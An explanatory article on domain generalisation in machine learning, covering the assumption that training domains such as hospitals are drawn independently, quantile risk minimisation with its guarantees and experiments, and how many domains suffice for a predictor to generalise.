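# The assumption of independently drawn domains in domain generalisation, and how to collect training data that meets it

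## What it means to draw domains independently

Domain generalisation is the part of machine learning concerned with predictors that have to work on data from sources that supplied none of their training data. In a common example, a team trains a diagnostic model on records from a handful of hospitals and then offers it to other hospitals. Each hospital is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own probability distribution over the inputs X (lab results, vital signs, images) and the label Y (the diagnosis). These distributions differ for technical reasons, such as how a laboratory collects its specimens, and because the people living nearby differ in diet, surroundings and genes. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) describes one consequence, called the Harvard-Stanford problem, in which a predictor trained at Harvard can make more errors on Stanford's patients than Stanford's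 own predictor does, and vice versa.

Standard learning theory is of little help here because its guarantees assume that every example, in training and in use, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Many theorists of domain generalisation apply the same assumption to domains. They suppose that the hospitals themselves are drawn independently from one distribution over hospitals, which makes the domains i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, build a guarantee on this assumption and admit that it is rarely true in practice.

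### Two levels of sampling

The domains come from a distribution, Q. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, call it a meta-distribution, since each of its outcomes is itself a distribution. A collector draws n hospitals, P₁ to Pₙ, independently from Q, then draws m patients independently within each hospital Pᵢ. When the model goes into service, its patients come from a new hospital, Pₙ₊₁, also drawn independently from Q. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give an example with schools, in which researchers sample classrooms in a city, then children within each classroom, and want to predict the test score of a child in a classroom they have not visited. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that Q could also describe possible changes to one hospital's equipment and set-up.

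The two sample sizes do different work, and a little arithmetic shows how different. Take a fixed predictor and estimate its average error rate from n hospitals with m patients each. If τ² is the variance of the error rate between hospitals and σ² the variance between patients within a hospital, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}.$$

The number of patients affects only the second term. Suppose the error rate averages 10% and varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Three hospitals with a million patients between them give a standard error of about 2.9 points, practically all of it from the first term. Another million patients from the same hospitals would not change that figure, because there would still be only three draws at the hospital level. A hundred hospitals with 1,000 patients each give a standard error of about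 0.5 points with a tenth of the data.

The same split appears in bounds for predictors fitted to the data. Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, proved a bound with one complexity term for the collection of tasks and another for the individual tasks (a task here is what other writers call a domain). With unlimited data from finitely many tasks, only the term for individual tasks goes to zero. Uncertainty within the tasks remains when there are unlimited tasks but little data in each.

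### Independence, and identical distribution

The assumption amounts to one equation. For any sets of domains A₁ to Aₙ₊₁,

$$\Pr(P_1 \in A_1, \ldots, P_{n+1} \in A_{n+1}) = Q(A_1) \times \cdots \times Q(A_{n+1}).$$

Writing the right-hand side as a product assumes that the domains are independent. Using the same Q in every factor, including the last one, for the test hospital, assumes that they are identically distributed. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

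When domains are drawn independently from Q, one domain provides no further information about another once Q is known. A researcher who already knew how hospitals vary across the country would therefore learn nothing about hospital B by studying hospital A. Without that knowledge, the researcher can still learn something about hospital B from hospital A, which is why training on hospital A is useful.

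Now suppose a country has 50 regions with ten hospitals each, and a researcher picks one region by lot and then three hospitals within it by lot. Every hospital in the country had the same chance of ending up in the study, so each of the three, taken singly, is a fair draw from Q. But they share a climate, a referral network and much of a population. After seeing two of them the researcher can guess a good deal about the third, even with full knowledge of the national picture. Identical distribution holds here and independence fails. The effective number of draws is somewhere between one and three, and probably nearer one if regions differ a lot. (Shared vendors and owners tie real hospitals together in a similar way.)

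*Rural Readiness* takes its title from the opposite failure, in which the data come from well-funded research hospitals but the model is needed in rural ones. A team could draw 200 research hospitals independently at random, then install the model in rural hospitals chosen the same way. All the hospitals would be independent of one another, but the training hospitals would come from one distribution and the test hospitals from another. This failure is worse than the one in the regional study because a larger sample does not fix it. The regional researcher could solve the problem by visiting more regions, but adding research hospitals only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong Q.

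A weaker condition, exchangeability, keeps identical distribution and relaxes independence. Domains are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when somebody shuffles their order:

$$\Pr(P_1, \ldots, P_N) = \Pr(P_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, P_{\pi(N)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi.$$

Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, because a product of probabilities is the same in any order, but not every exchangeable sequence is i.i.d. *Do Finetti* (2024), a paper on causal effects in exchangeable data, gives the Pólya urn as a counterexample. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Red then black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does black then red, so order doesn't matter. But the draws are not independent, because a first red ball raises the chance of a second from 1/2 to 2/3. By de Finetti's theorem,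 an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if somebody had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn from it independently.

The three hospitals from one region are exchangeable with each other. All four hospitals are exchangeable if the test hospital is also drawn from that region, but not if it is drawn from the whole country, because swapping it with one of the three would then break up the regional cluster. So exchangeability is useful only if it includes the test hospital.

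Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, point out that a new observation from a new group is not exchangeable with the pooled observations from old groups if any old group contributes more than one. For example, two patients from the same hospital tend to resemble each other more than either resembles a patient from a new hospital. The hospitals are exchangeable, and so are the patients within each hospital, but the pooled list of patients is not.

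### Three things a predictor might be good at

A predictor f has a risk in each domain e, meaning its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

If the loss ℓ is one for a wrong diagnosis and zero for a right one, a hospital's risk is its error rate. Each hospital has its own risk, and Eastwood and colleagues describe three ways to summarise these risks in one number.

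The average-case goal is to minimise the mean risk over Q:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}\, R^e(f).$$

The worst-case goal is to minimise the largest risk over the set of all possible domains, with no reference to how likely any of them is:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The probabilistic goal is to find the lowest level t such that the risk stays at or below t with probability at least α when the domain comes from Q:

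$$\min_{f,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim Q}\{R^e(f) \le t\} \ge \alpha.$$

A predictor's quantile risk is the smallest such t, and Eastwood and colleagues propose quantile risk minimisation to reduce it.

The three goals can favour different models. For example, across ten equally likely hospitals, model A might have an error rate of 5% in nine and 40% in the tenth, while model B has 9% in all ten. Model A has the lower average error, 8.5% against 9%, but model B has the lower worst-case error, 9% against 40%. Under the probabilistic goal, the choice depends on α. At α = 0.9, the goal can leave out the tenth hospital, so A is better, with an error rate of 5%. At α = 0.95, the goal has to include the tenth hospital, so B is better.

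Q appears in two of these formulas, where it also determines what the result means. If Q gives each hospital equal weight, a clinic with 20 beds counts as much as a teaching hospital with 1,000. A buyer who cares about patients rather than institutions would want a Q that weights hospitals by the number of patients they treat. The worst-case formula doesn't require a choice of weights, but Eastwood and colleagues note that it cannot be solved from a finite set of training domains without restrictions on how the domains may differ.

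### Why something has to link the old hospitals to the new

No one can promise low error on test domains without assuming something about them. In the simplest case, described by Dwork and colleagues, the observed populations are all identical and the new one differs markedly from them, so there is little reason to expect lessons from the old ones to carry over. Albuquerque and colleagues also point out that, for any predictor, someone can construct a distribution on which it does badly.

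Dwork and colleagues studied what can still be guaranteed without assuming a link between the training hospitals and the new one. Their learner discards every candidate predictor whose error is too high on at least one training hospital. On the new hospital, it then only has to do about as well as the worst remaining candidate. This guarantee is strong if all the remaining candidates do well on rural patients, but it allows terrible performance if some of them do terribly, and the training data can't be used to tell which is the case.

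I.i.d. domains are one way to supply the link. The main alternative is to restrict the kind of shift that can occur between one domain and another, and the literature has several versions:

- Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label given the inputs stays the same. One hospital has older patients than another, but two patients with the same scan and the same lab results have the same chance of disease wherever they turn up.
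- Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the inputs given the label do not. Pneumonia is commoner in one hospital, and looks the same on an X-ray in both.
- Under an invariant mechanism for the label, the process by which its causes produce Y stays fixed while the distributions of the inputs may change.

Eastwood and colleagues use a toy model in which a cause X₁ produces Y, and Y produces an effect X₂ with an amount of noise that varies by domain. In their simulation, X₂ predicts Y better than X₁ does, but less consistently across domains. A learner that minimises average error therefore relies on X₂ and predicts poorly in domains where the noise is large. A predictor that uses only X₁ gives up some accuracy but has the same risk in every domain. Albuquerque and colleagues instead restrict where the new domain can lie. Their bound on the risk in the new domain grows with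 that domain's distance from the nearest mixture of the training domains.

Eastwood and colleagues object that restrictions on the shift are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows the mechanism behind it. That is fair, though their own assumption, that domains are i.i.d., is also hard to verify from a finished data set. The stronger argument for their assumption is that a collector can choose how hospitals get into a training set, but can't control whether disease looks the same in two hospitals. However, a restriction on the shift is more useful when it is true, because a predictor built on a mechanism that really is invariant keeps working in hospitals unlike any that Q would produce. A guarantee based on random draws doesn't cover those hospitals.

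### From Baxter to Muandet

The two-level model is older than the term "domain generalisation". Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, described a learner in an "environment" of related tasks, made up of the set of all possible tasks and a distribution Q over them. The learner draws n tasks from Q and m examples from each. It uses these to find a good set of candidate predictors, such as a set of useful features for a neural network, rather than a single finished predictor. It then trains afresh on labelled examples from each new task. Baxter proved that if both n and m are large enough, a set that does well on the training tasks will also do well, on average, on new tasks from Q. He added that results on some tasks can be very bad even when the average is good, and used Markov's inequality to limit the share of such tasks. If the average loss is 5%, at most a quarter of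 tasks can have a loss of 20% or more.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, studied the case where the new task has no labels. Their example was classifying the cells in a blood sample, where each patient is a domain and an expert has already labelled the samples of earlier patients. They assumed that the patients' distributions are i.i.d. draws from one distribution over distributions, and measured success by the average error over that distribution. Both the inputs and the relation of label to input could change from patient to patient, so they did not assume covariate shift. Their predictor therefore takes in the new patient's whole unlabelled sample along with the cell to be classified. Their error bound has a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of training patients and that more cells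 per patient cannot remove. In an experiment with ten patients for training and 25 for testing, the method misclassified 2.29% of cells, against 2.32% for simply pooling all the data, which is only weak evidence that it works better. In a longer version of the work, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) credit the two-stage sampling model to Baxter.

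Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) combined the two kinds of link in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*. They kept the blood samples and the distribution over domains, and added a restriction on the shift. They assumed that the probability of the label given the inputs is stable, or at least varies smoothly with the distribution of the inputs. Their algorithm looks for a transformation of the data that makes the training domains more alike while preserving the relation between inputs and label.

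The sampling assumption is still in use. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), for example, begins with N training domains sampled i.i.d. from a single distribution. The goal has changed more than the assumption. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) criticise earlier work for achieving low error only in expectation over the choice of test domain.

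### Words for how hospitals get into a data set

The theory takes the draw from Q as given, but in practice someone has to make it, and terms from survey statistics describe how. The target population is the full set of domains in which the system will be used, say every hospital in the United States. The sampling frame is the list from which the collector draws, perhaps a government register. The two seldom match exactly. A register will miss a hospital that opened last month and may still include one that closed. In a probability sample, every domain on the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, as long as the collector can correct for them. A convenience sample consists of domains that were willing to take part, familiar to the collector or easy to reach, such as hospitals where the researchers' former colleagues work.

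A convenience sample gives no grounds for assuming that domains are independent or identically distributed. Willing hospitals may differ from unwilling ones, and colleagues' hospitals may resemble each other. A probability sample supports the assumption of identical distribution if the sampling frame covers the target population and the collector accounts for unequal chances of selection, but it doesn't guarantee independence. For example, a researcher could pick one region at random and then three hospitals within it, giving every hospital in the country a known 3 in 500 chance of selection, but all three hospitals would still come from the same region.

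## Quantile risk minimisation: a guarantee for most new domains

Eastwood and colleagues developed quantile risk minimisation to provide a probabilistic guarantee that covers most new hospitals. They argued that a predictor with low average risk, one of the usual goals, can still do badly in a large group of domains, while a learner that guards against the worst possible domain, the other usual goal, gives up accuracy to protect against events that rarely happen. Quantile risk minimisation places no restriction on how one hospital may differ from another, so its guarantee depends entirely on the domains being i.i.d.

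### From a probability to a quantile

The probabilistic goal has two unknowns, the predictor f and the risk level t. To eliminate t, write F_f(t) for the share of domains in which the risk of f is at most t. This curve describes the predictor's risk distribution, and the quantile risk is its α-quantile, F_f⁻¹(α). Only the choice of predictor is left:

$$\min_f \; F_f^{-1}(\alpha).$$

The risk distribution is much easier to estimate than Q, which covers everything that can vary between hospitals, such as scanners, staff, patients and coding habits, and which nobody can write down. A predictor's risk at each hospital is a single number. If a collector draws n hospitals independently from Q, the n risks are independent draws from the risk distribution, and estimating a distribution of single numbers from independent draws is a standard problem in statistics. Looking only at risks loses information,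 since two hospitals can have the same risk for quite different reasons.

The user chooses α before training. At α = 0.9, the user accepts that one new hospital in ten may have a risk above the stated level. At α = 1, the goal is to minimise the worst-case risk over all domains with a non-zero chance of occurring. At α = 0.5, the goal is to minimise the median risk across domains, which is the same as minimising the average risk if every predictor's mean and median risk are equal. In finance, the α-quantile of a distribution of losses is called value at risk.

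### The algorithm

Nobody knows the true risk distribution, so the practical version, empirical quantile risk minimisation, estimates it again at every training step:

1. Compute the predictor's average loss on the data from each training domain. This gives n numbers, R̂₁ to R̂ₙ.
2. Turn these numbers into a smooth distribution by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each number and averages the curves. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function and h for the width of the bell curves, the estimate is

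$$\hat F_f(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\hat R_i}{h}\right), \qquad h = \left(\frac{4}{3n}\right)^{1/5}\hat\sigma,$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the n risks. (Other rules for h are possible.)

3. Find the value q at which this curve reaches α. There is no formula for q, so the algorithm repeatedly halves an interval that contains it, up to 32 times.
4. Change the predictor's parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers q, and return to the start.

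Suppose ten training hospitals have error rates of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 13%. The standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points and the bell curves have a width of 1.7. At α = 0.9 the smoothed estimate is 11.2%. Holding the width fixed, the hospital at 13% then supplies 44% of the gradient, the one at 9% supplies 33% and the one at 8% supplies 13%. The other seven share the remaining 10%. Ordinary training on equal-sized data sets would give each hospital 10%. (Actual training uses a smoother loss than the error rate, which has no useful gradient.)

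Smoothing matters most at the top of the range. The raw curve for these ten hospitals reaches 1 at 13%, which amounts to assuming that no new hospital will be worse than the worst one in training. But if all eleven hospitals are independent draws from Q, the new one has a 1 in 11 chance of being the worst. A bell curve centred on 13% extends above it, so the smoothed estimate can exceed every risk in the data. At α = 0.99 it is 15.2%. That figure comes from the assumed shape and width of the bell curve, because no hospital in the data had an error rate that high. Eastwood and colleagues note that different rules for choosing the width encode different assumptions about how heavy the upper tail is.

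Eastwood and colleagues also offer a simpler estimate, which treats the risks as normally distributed and sets q to their mean plus Φ⁻¹(α) standard deviations. The multiplier is 1.28 at α = 0.9 and grows without limit as α approaches 1, so minimising q comes to depend almost entirely on making the risks equal. For linear models with squared-error loss, they proved that among predictors with equal risk across the training domains, the one with the lowest risk uses the true causal coefficients for Y, provided that the causal predictor's risk is the same in every domain and that the training domains differ in enough ways. The result does not require randomly drawn domains, and a collector could meet its conditions by picking varied hospitals on purpose. But it restricts how the domains can differ, which is the kind of assumption the method was meant to avoid.

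### The theorem

Training picks the predictor with the lowest estimated quantile, which favours predictors that happened to be lucky on the training hospitals. A useful guarantee therefore has to hold for every candidate predictor at once. In its short form (Theorem 4.1), with n domains and m examples from each, the guarantee is that with high probability

$$\sup_{f}\left|F_f^{-1}(\alpha-\epsilon_2)-\hat F_f^{-1}(\alpha)\right|\le\epsilon_1.$$

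The error ε₁ is an amount of risk that goes to zero as m grows, and ε₂ is a share of domains that goes to zero as n grows.

The full form, Theorem D.1, puts numbers on this and bounds the error in one direction only, the one that matters to a user:

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{f}\; \big(F_f^{-1}(\alpha-B-\epsilon)-\hat F_f^{-1}(\alpha)\big) > t_m\Big]\;\le\;\delta+8\,N_{\epsilon/16}\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/(64L)}.$$

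The symbols are as follows:

- t_m is the largest error in any hospital's risk that comes from having only m patients there, and δ is the chance that some hospital exceeds it.
- B is the bias that smoothing adds to the risk curve.
- N is a covering number, the number of curves needed to approximate every possible estimated risk curve to within ε/16.
- L limits how much the smoothed curve can change when the raw one does. For kernel density estimates it is 1.

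Suppose α = 0.9, ε = 0.1, there is no bias, and the estimated quantile is an error rate of 12%. If the bound holds, at least 80% of new hospitals have an error rate of at most 12% plus t_m.

Wider bell curves lower the covering number but raise the bias. At the width that best balances the two, the tolerance shrinks roughly as (log n / n)^(β/(2β+1)), where β measures how smooth the true risk distributions are. When β = 1, the exponent is 1/3, so halving the tolerance takes around eight times as many hospitals.

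### Where the proof needs independent domains

The proof has to compare an estimated risk curve with its average over all possible draws from Q, which is unobservable. It replaces that average with a ghost sample, an imaginary second set of n hospitals. Suppose that for some predictor, the curve from the real hospitals differs from the average by more than ε. If the ghost curve for that predictor is within ε/2 of the average at least half the time, the two curves differ by more than ε/2 at least half the time. The chance that the real curve is off by more than ε for some predictor is therefore at most twice the chance that the real and ghost curves differ by more than ε/2 for some predictor.

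This argument works only if the ghost hospitals are independent of the real ones, because otherwise both curves could be wrong in the same direction. The hospitals within each sample must also be independent of one another, or nearly so, because otherwise their average may not approach the true value as the sample grows. If each sample came from a single region chosen at random, the ghost curve would describe a second region, and comparing the two curves would reveal little about the country as a whole.

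The number of candidate predictors is usually infinite, so the proof next sorts the possible risk curves into N groups and adds up the chance of failure over the groups.

What remains is a question about a single predictor, and here the proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For n independent draws from a distribution with curve F, and F̂ for the raw curve of the draws,

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_t \big|F(t)-\hat F(t)\big| > \epsilon\Big] \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

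The inequality holds for a distribution of any shape and for all risk levels t at once. But the draws, here the hospitals' risks, must be independent and all come from F.

The middle step has a gap, which is separate from the question of independence. Suppose every record contains a code for its hospital, and the class of predictors includes, for every finite list of hospitals, one that is always right in the listed hospitals and always wrong elsewhere. With n training hospitals, the raw risk curve can take only n + 1 shapes, because it depends only on how many of the n are on the list. The covering number is therefore small, and the bound implies success for large n. But the learner can pick the predictor whose list is exactly the training hospitals. That predictor has zero risk in all of them and is wrong about every patient in practically any new one. So the theorem as stated can't be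 right for every class of predictors. A sound version would have to count predictors by how they behave across all domains, since two predictors with the same curve on one sample can have very different curves on the next. The gap doesn't affect a single predictor, or a small set of predictors, fixed in advance.

### What a given number of domains buys

Suppose a team has a finished predictor and tests it in 100 hospitals drawn independently from Q, with enough patients in each to measure its risk accurately. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05 gives

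$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 100}} \approx 0.136.$$

If the predictor's error rate is below 10% in 90 of the 100 hospitals, the team can be 95% confident that it is below 10% in at least 76% of all hospitals. The margin of 0.136 applies to every risk level at once. A team that chooses one level in advance can use the ordinary formula for a proportion, which gives a margin of about 0.06 here.

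If the 100 hospitals come from ten regions, ten from each, and hospitals in the same region have identical risks, the team has only ten independent draws and the margin grows to 0.43. With 100 independently drawn research hospitals, the margin would still be 0.136, but it would apply to the curve for research hospitals, which is the wrong curve if the model is meant for rural ones.

The uniform bound is far more demanding. Even with a covering number of 1, no bias, L = 1 and unlimited patients, a tolerance of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires

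$$n = \frac{64 \ln 160}{0.1^2} \approx 32{,}500$$

domains. The same tolerance for one fixed predictor takes 185. Most of the difference arises because the proof's successive approximations cut the tolerance to an eighth of its original size before the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality comes in, and the required number of domains rises with the square of that factor. The published constant is also looser than it has to be. Putting L = 1 into the last step of the proof gives about 16,200 domains, which is still more than the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States.

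Eastwood and colleagues suggest drawing 100 hospitals at random. For that number, the uniform bound gives a tolerance of 1.8, which guarantees nothing because a share of domains cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that α is a precise probability only when there are many domains, but say that with few domains it still controls how cautious the predictor is.

A collector can get a usable guarantee more easily by holding some hospitals out of training. The predictor is fixed once training ends, so the simple inequality applies to its risks in the held-out hospitals, however the team chose the predictor. With 185 held-out hospitals, the margin is 0.1. These hospitals must still be drawn independently from the same Q as the hospitals where the model will be used, but the training hospitals no longer need to be. The drawback is that the team can't use the 185 hospitals for training.

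### Experiments where the assumption holds, and where it may not

In 2022, Eastwood and colleagues tested the method first on simulated data that meet the assumption exactly. In their toy model, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and only the noise in X₂ varies between domains. They drew 1,000 domains independently from Q, with 200,000 examples in each. Because they knew Q, they could compare estimated quantiles with true ones. For each quantile they examined, the predictor trained at the matching α had the lowest risk.

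A short calculation shows what the learner does here. The noise in Y has a variance of 2. Let s be the variance of the noise in X₂ in a given domain. A predictor that puts weight b on X₂ and 1 − b on X₁ has a risk of

$$2(1-b)^2 + b^2 s.$$

For any fixed b other than zero, the risk rises with s, so the α-quantile of the risk is the risk in the domain where s equals its own α-quantile, s_α. The best weight is therefore b = 2/(2 + s_α). If s_α is 1, the predictor puts two thirds of its weight on X₂ and has a quantile risk of 0.67. In a domain where s is 10, the same predictor has a risk of 4.7, while a predictor that uses only the cause has a risk of 2. As α approaches 1, s_α grows and the weight on X₂ falls towards zero, which matches the simulation. When the researchers reduced the number of domains, the estimated quantiles became less accurate.

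iWildCam is closer to real use. It contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the task is to identify which of 182 species appears. Each camera location is a domain, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The figures below are average losses, so lower is better and values above 1 are possible.

| Training | Mean | 0.25 quantile | Median | 0.75 quantile | 0.90 quantile | 0.99 quantile | Worst |
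|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 0.46 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

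Ordinary training gave a 0.90 quantile of 2.73, and training at α = 0.9 cut it by a third, to 1.81. But only the versions trained at α = 0.9 and 0.99 were the best at their own quantiles, whereas the method's derivation suggests that every version should be. The version trained at α = 0.25 did worse at the 0.25 quantile than ordinary training.

More surprisingly, training at α = 0.9 also lowered the mean, from 1.31 to 0.98, even though ordinary training is meant to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest two reasons. With only 48 test cameras, the test set may differ from the training set by chance. The test cameras may also not be i.i.d. draws from Q, since test domains in the benchmark collection that includes iWildCam tend to be harder than the training domains. In that case, the method's caution may have helped because the test set was harder than the training set. That would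 be useful in practice, but the theorem does not cover it. A third possibility is that ordinary training averages over photographs, so cameras with many pictures count for more.

Even if the test cameras were i.i.d., 48 of them would determine a risk curve only to within 0.196. The measured 0.90 quantile could be the true quantile at any level from about 0.70 upwards, and the measured 0.99 quantile depends on one or two cameras. For the 243 training domains, the uniform bound gives a tolerance above 1, so it guarantees nothing here.

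OGB-MolPCBA, a data set for predicting the properties of molecules, has plenty of domains, with 44,930 for training and 43,793 for testing. On the most favourable assumptions the uniform bound would give a tolerance of 0.085. But each domain has only 3.6 molecules on average, so the estimated risk in any one domain is mostly noise, and the term t_m would be very large. Ordinary training had the lowest mean loss, 0.051, against 0.052 for α = 0.9. The 0.90 quantile fell from 0.13 to 0.12 and the 0.99 quantile from 0.49 to 0.47. The loss in the worst domain fell much further, from 16.04 to 10.81, and to 7.16 at α = 0.99, but that figure describes a single domain that may contain only a few molecules. (For two rival methods, IRM and GroupDRO, the published quantiles are identical to those for iWildCam, evidently a copying error, so they can't serve as a comparison.)

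ColoredMNIST is designed to break the assumption. The task is to decide whether a red or green handwritten digit is below five. Red digits are labelled as below five 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. A model given ordinary training relied on colour and reached 27.9% accuracy in the test domain. Quantile risk minimisation reached 71.4% when it started from a model that had already had some ordinary training, and 53.4% when it started from scratch. A model trained on grey digits reached 72.1%.

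Two domains drawn at 80% and 90% give no reason to expect a third at 10%, so the sampling guarantee can't explain this success. The method succeeds because it pushes the domains' risks to be equal as α approaches 1. The researchers tried values of α from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which make no sense as probabilities estimated from two domains. They also chose between these values using data from the test domain, as earlier work on this benchmark had done, but a collector with no data from the new hospital could not do that.

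They also tested the method on five image collections with only four or six domains each, which is too few to compare quantiles. Its average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for CORAL, the best of the other methods.

### What later work has made of it

The method is also a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the doctoral thesis of Robey (2024), one of the method's two lead authors. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, object that the engineer has to set α during training, although the doctor who uses the model may know more about how much risk is acceptable. In their example, an engineer trains a model on data from European hospitals without knowing whether it will be used in Europe or elsewhere. They propose training for a range of attitudes to risk, from the average case to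 the worst case, and letting the doctor choose one at deployment. They replace the quantile with conditional value at risk, the average risk in the worst share of domains, for example the worst 10%.

Quantile risk minimisation solves a real problem, but it still relies on the sampling assumption. If all the training hospitals are in Europe, a doctor elsewhere who asks for good performance in the worst 10% of hospitals will get a model tuned to the worst 10% of European ones.

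Singh and colleagues also make a more basic objection, drawn from the statistician Peter Walley. They argue that if a learner's probabilities are supposed to guide decisions, a distribution over distributions has to reduce to a single distribution, so assuming that Q exists amounts to making the ordinary i.i.d. assumption. That is true of one patient from one randomly chosen hospital, whose data follow the average of all the hospitals' distributions. It is less convincing when the goal concerns whole hospitals. If the hospitals are of equal size, the earlier model A, which did badly in one hospital out of ten, makes as many errors overall as a model with an error rate of 8.5% everywhere. The average distribution can't distinguish the two models, but Q can, because model A's 0.95-quantile risk is 40% and the other model's is 8.5%.

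A later paper, *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, reverses the problem. The user fixes an acceptable error rate, say 30%, and the learner tries to keep the share of domains where its error exceeds that rate small. To do this, it minimises the largest error among the training domains. The guarantee still requires i.i.d. domains, and also assumes that some predictor in the class does acceptably well in all of them. But the required number of domains depends on how the predictors behave across domains, not on the possible shapes of a risk curve. By that measure, no number of training hospitals is enough for the class of predictors that memorise lists of hospitals.

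## How many independently drawn domains are enough

A team that plans to sample hospitals needs to know how many to sample. The fullest theory of that number, known as the domain sample complexity, is in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* by Dwork, Hu and Shao. With τ for the error rate that the team can accept in a single hospital, and γ for the share of hospitals in which it can put up with a higher one, the goal is a predictor f for which

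$$\Pr_{e \sim Q}\{R^e(f) > \tau\} \le \gamma.$$

With τ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the error rate has to be at most 30% in at least 90% of hospitals. Besides i.i.d. domains, the theory assumes only that some candidate predictor has an error rate of at most τ − α in every hospital that Q can produce, where α is a margin.

### Hospitals that a class of predictors can shatter

The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the classic measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class contains every rule that flags a patient as ill when a blood marker is at or above some cut-off. This class can label any single patient either way, because a low enough cut-off flags the patient and a high enough one does not. But if two patients have different marker levels, no cut-off flags only the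 one with the lower level. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1.

The domain shattering dimension applies the same idea to whole domains. A class of predictors shatters a set S of hospitals if, for every subset E of S, the class contains a predictor f with

$$R^e(f) < \tau - \alpha \;\text{ for } e \in E, \qquad R^e(f) > \tau \;\text{ for } e \in S \setminus E.$$

The dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

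For example, suppose that in each of two hospitals 60% of patients are healthy and have a marker level of 0. In hospital A the other 40% are ill, half of them with a level of 0 and half with a level of 2. In hospital B, 20% are ill with a level of 1, and the last 20% are healthy with a level of 3. Four cut-offs give these error rates:

| Cut-off | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
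| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |

With τ = 30% and a margin of 5 points, 20% is a success and 40% is a failure. All four combinations of success and failure occur across hospitals A and B, so the cut-off rules shatter the pair. Data from hospital A alone therefore can't show whether a cut-off that works there will also work in B.

The cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1 but can shatter two hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao proved that, for a margin α, a class with VC dimension v has a domain shattering dimension of at most order v log(1/α), and they constructed classes that reach this limit. Any class that is learnable from one domain in the ordinary sense is therefore also learnable across domains, though a smaller margin may require more domains.

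The dimension can also be far below this limit. Two hospitals are close if every predictor that achieves τ in at least one of them has error rates in the two that differ by at most α/2. If every hospital is close to one of k representative hospitals, d is at most k, because no predictor can succeed in one hospital and fail in another when both are close to the same representative. If 12 representatives were enough for all American hospitals, d would be at most 12, even for a very flexible class of predictors. Nobody knows d for real hospitals, and Dwork, Hu and Shao acknowledge that it is generally hard to compute.

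### From the dimension to a number of hospitals

Their training rule picks the predictor whose largest measured error among the training hospitals is smallest:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \max_{i \le n} \hat R_i(f).$$

Ordinary training can fail at this task because it minimises only the average error. It would select a predictor with an error rate of 0% in half the hospitals and 50% in the rest over one with 30% in every hospital.

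If the team measures every error rate accurately enough, the share of hospitals in which the chosen predictor exceeds τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

$$\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Because the hospitals are drawn independently, a predictor that exceeds τ in more than a share γ of all hospitals has at most a (1 − γ)ⁿ chance of staying within τ in all n sampled hospitals. The proof then adds up these chances over all the ways predictors can behave on a sample of hospitals, and d limits the number of ways.

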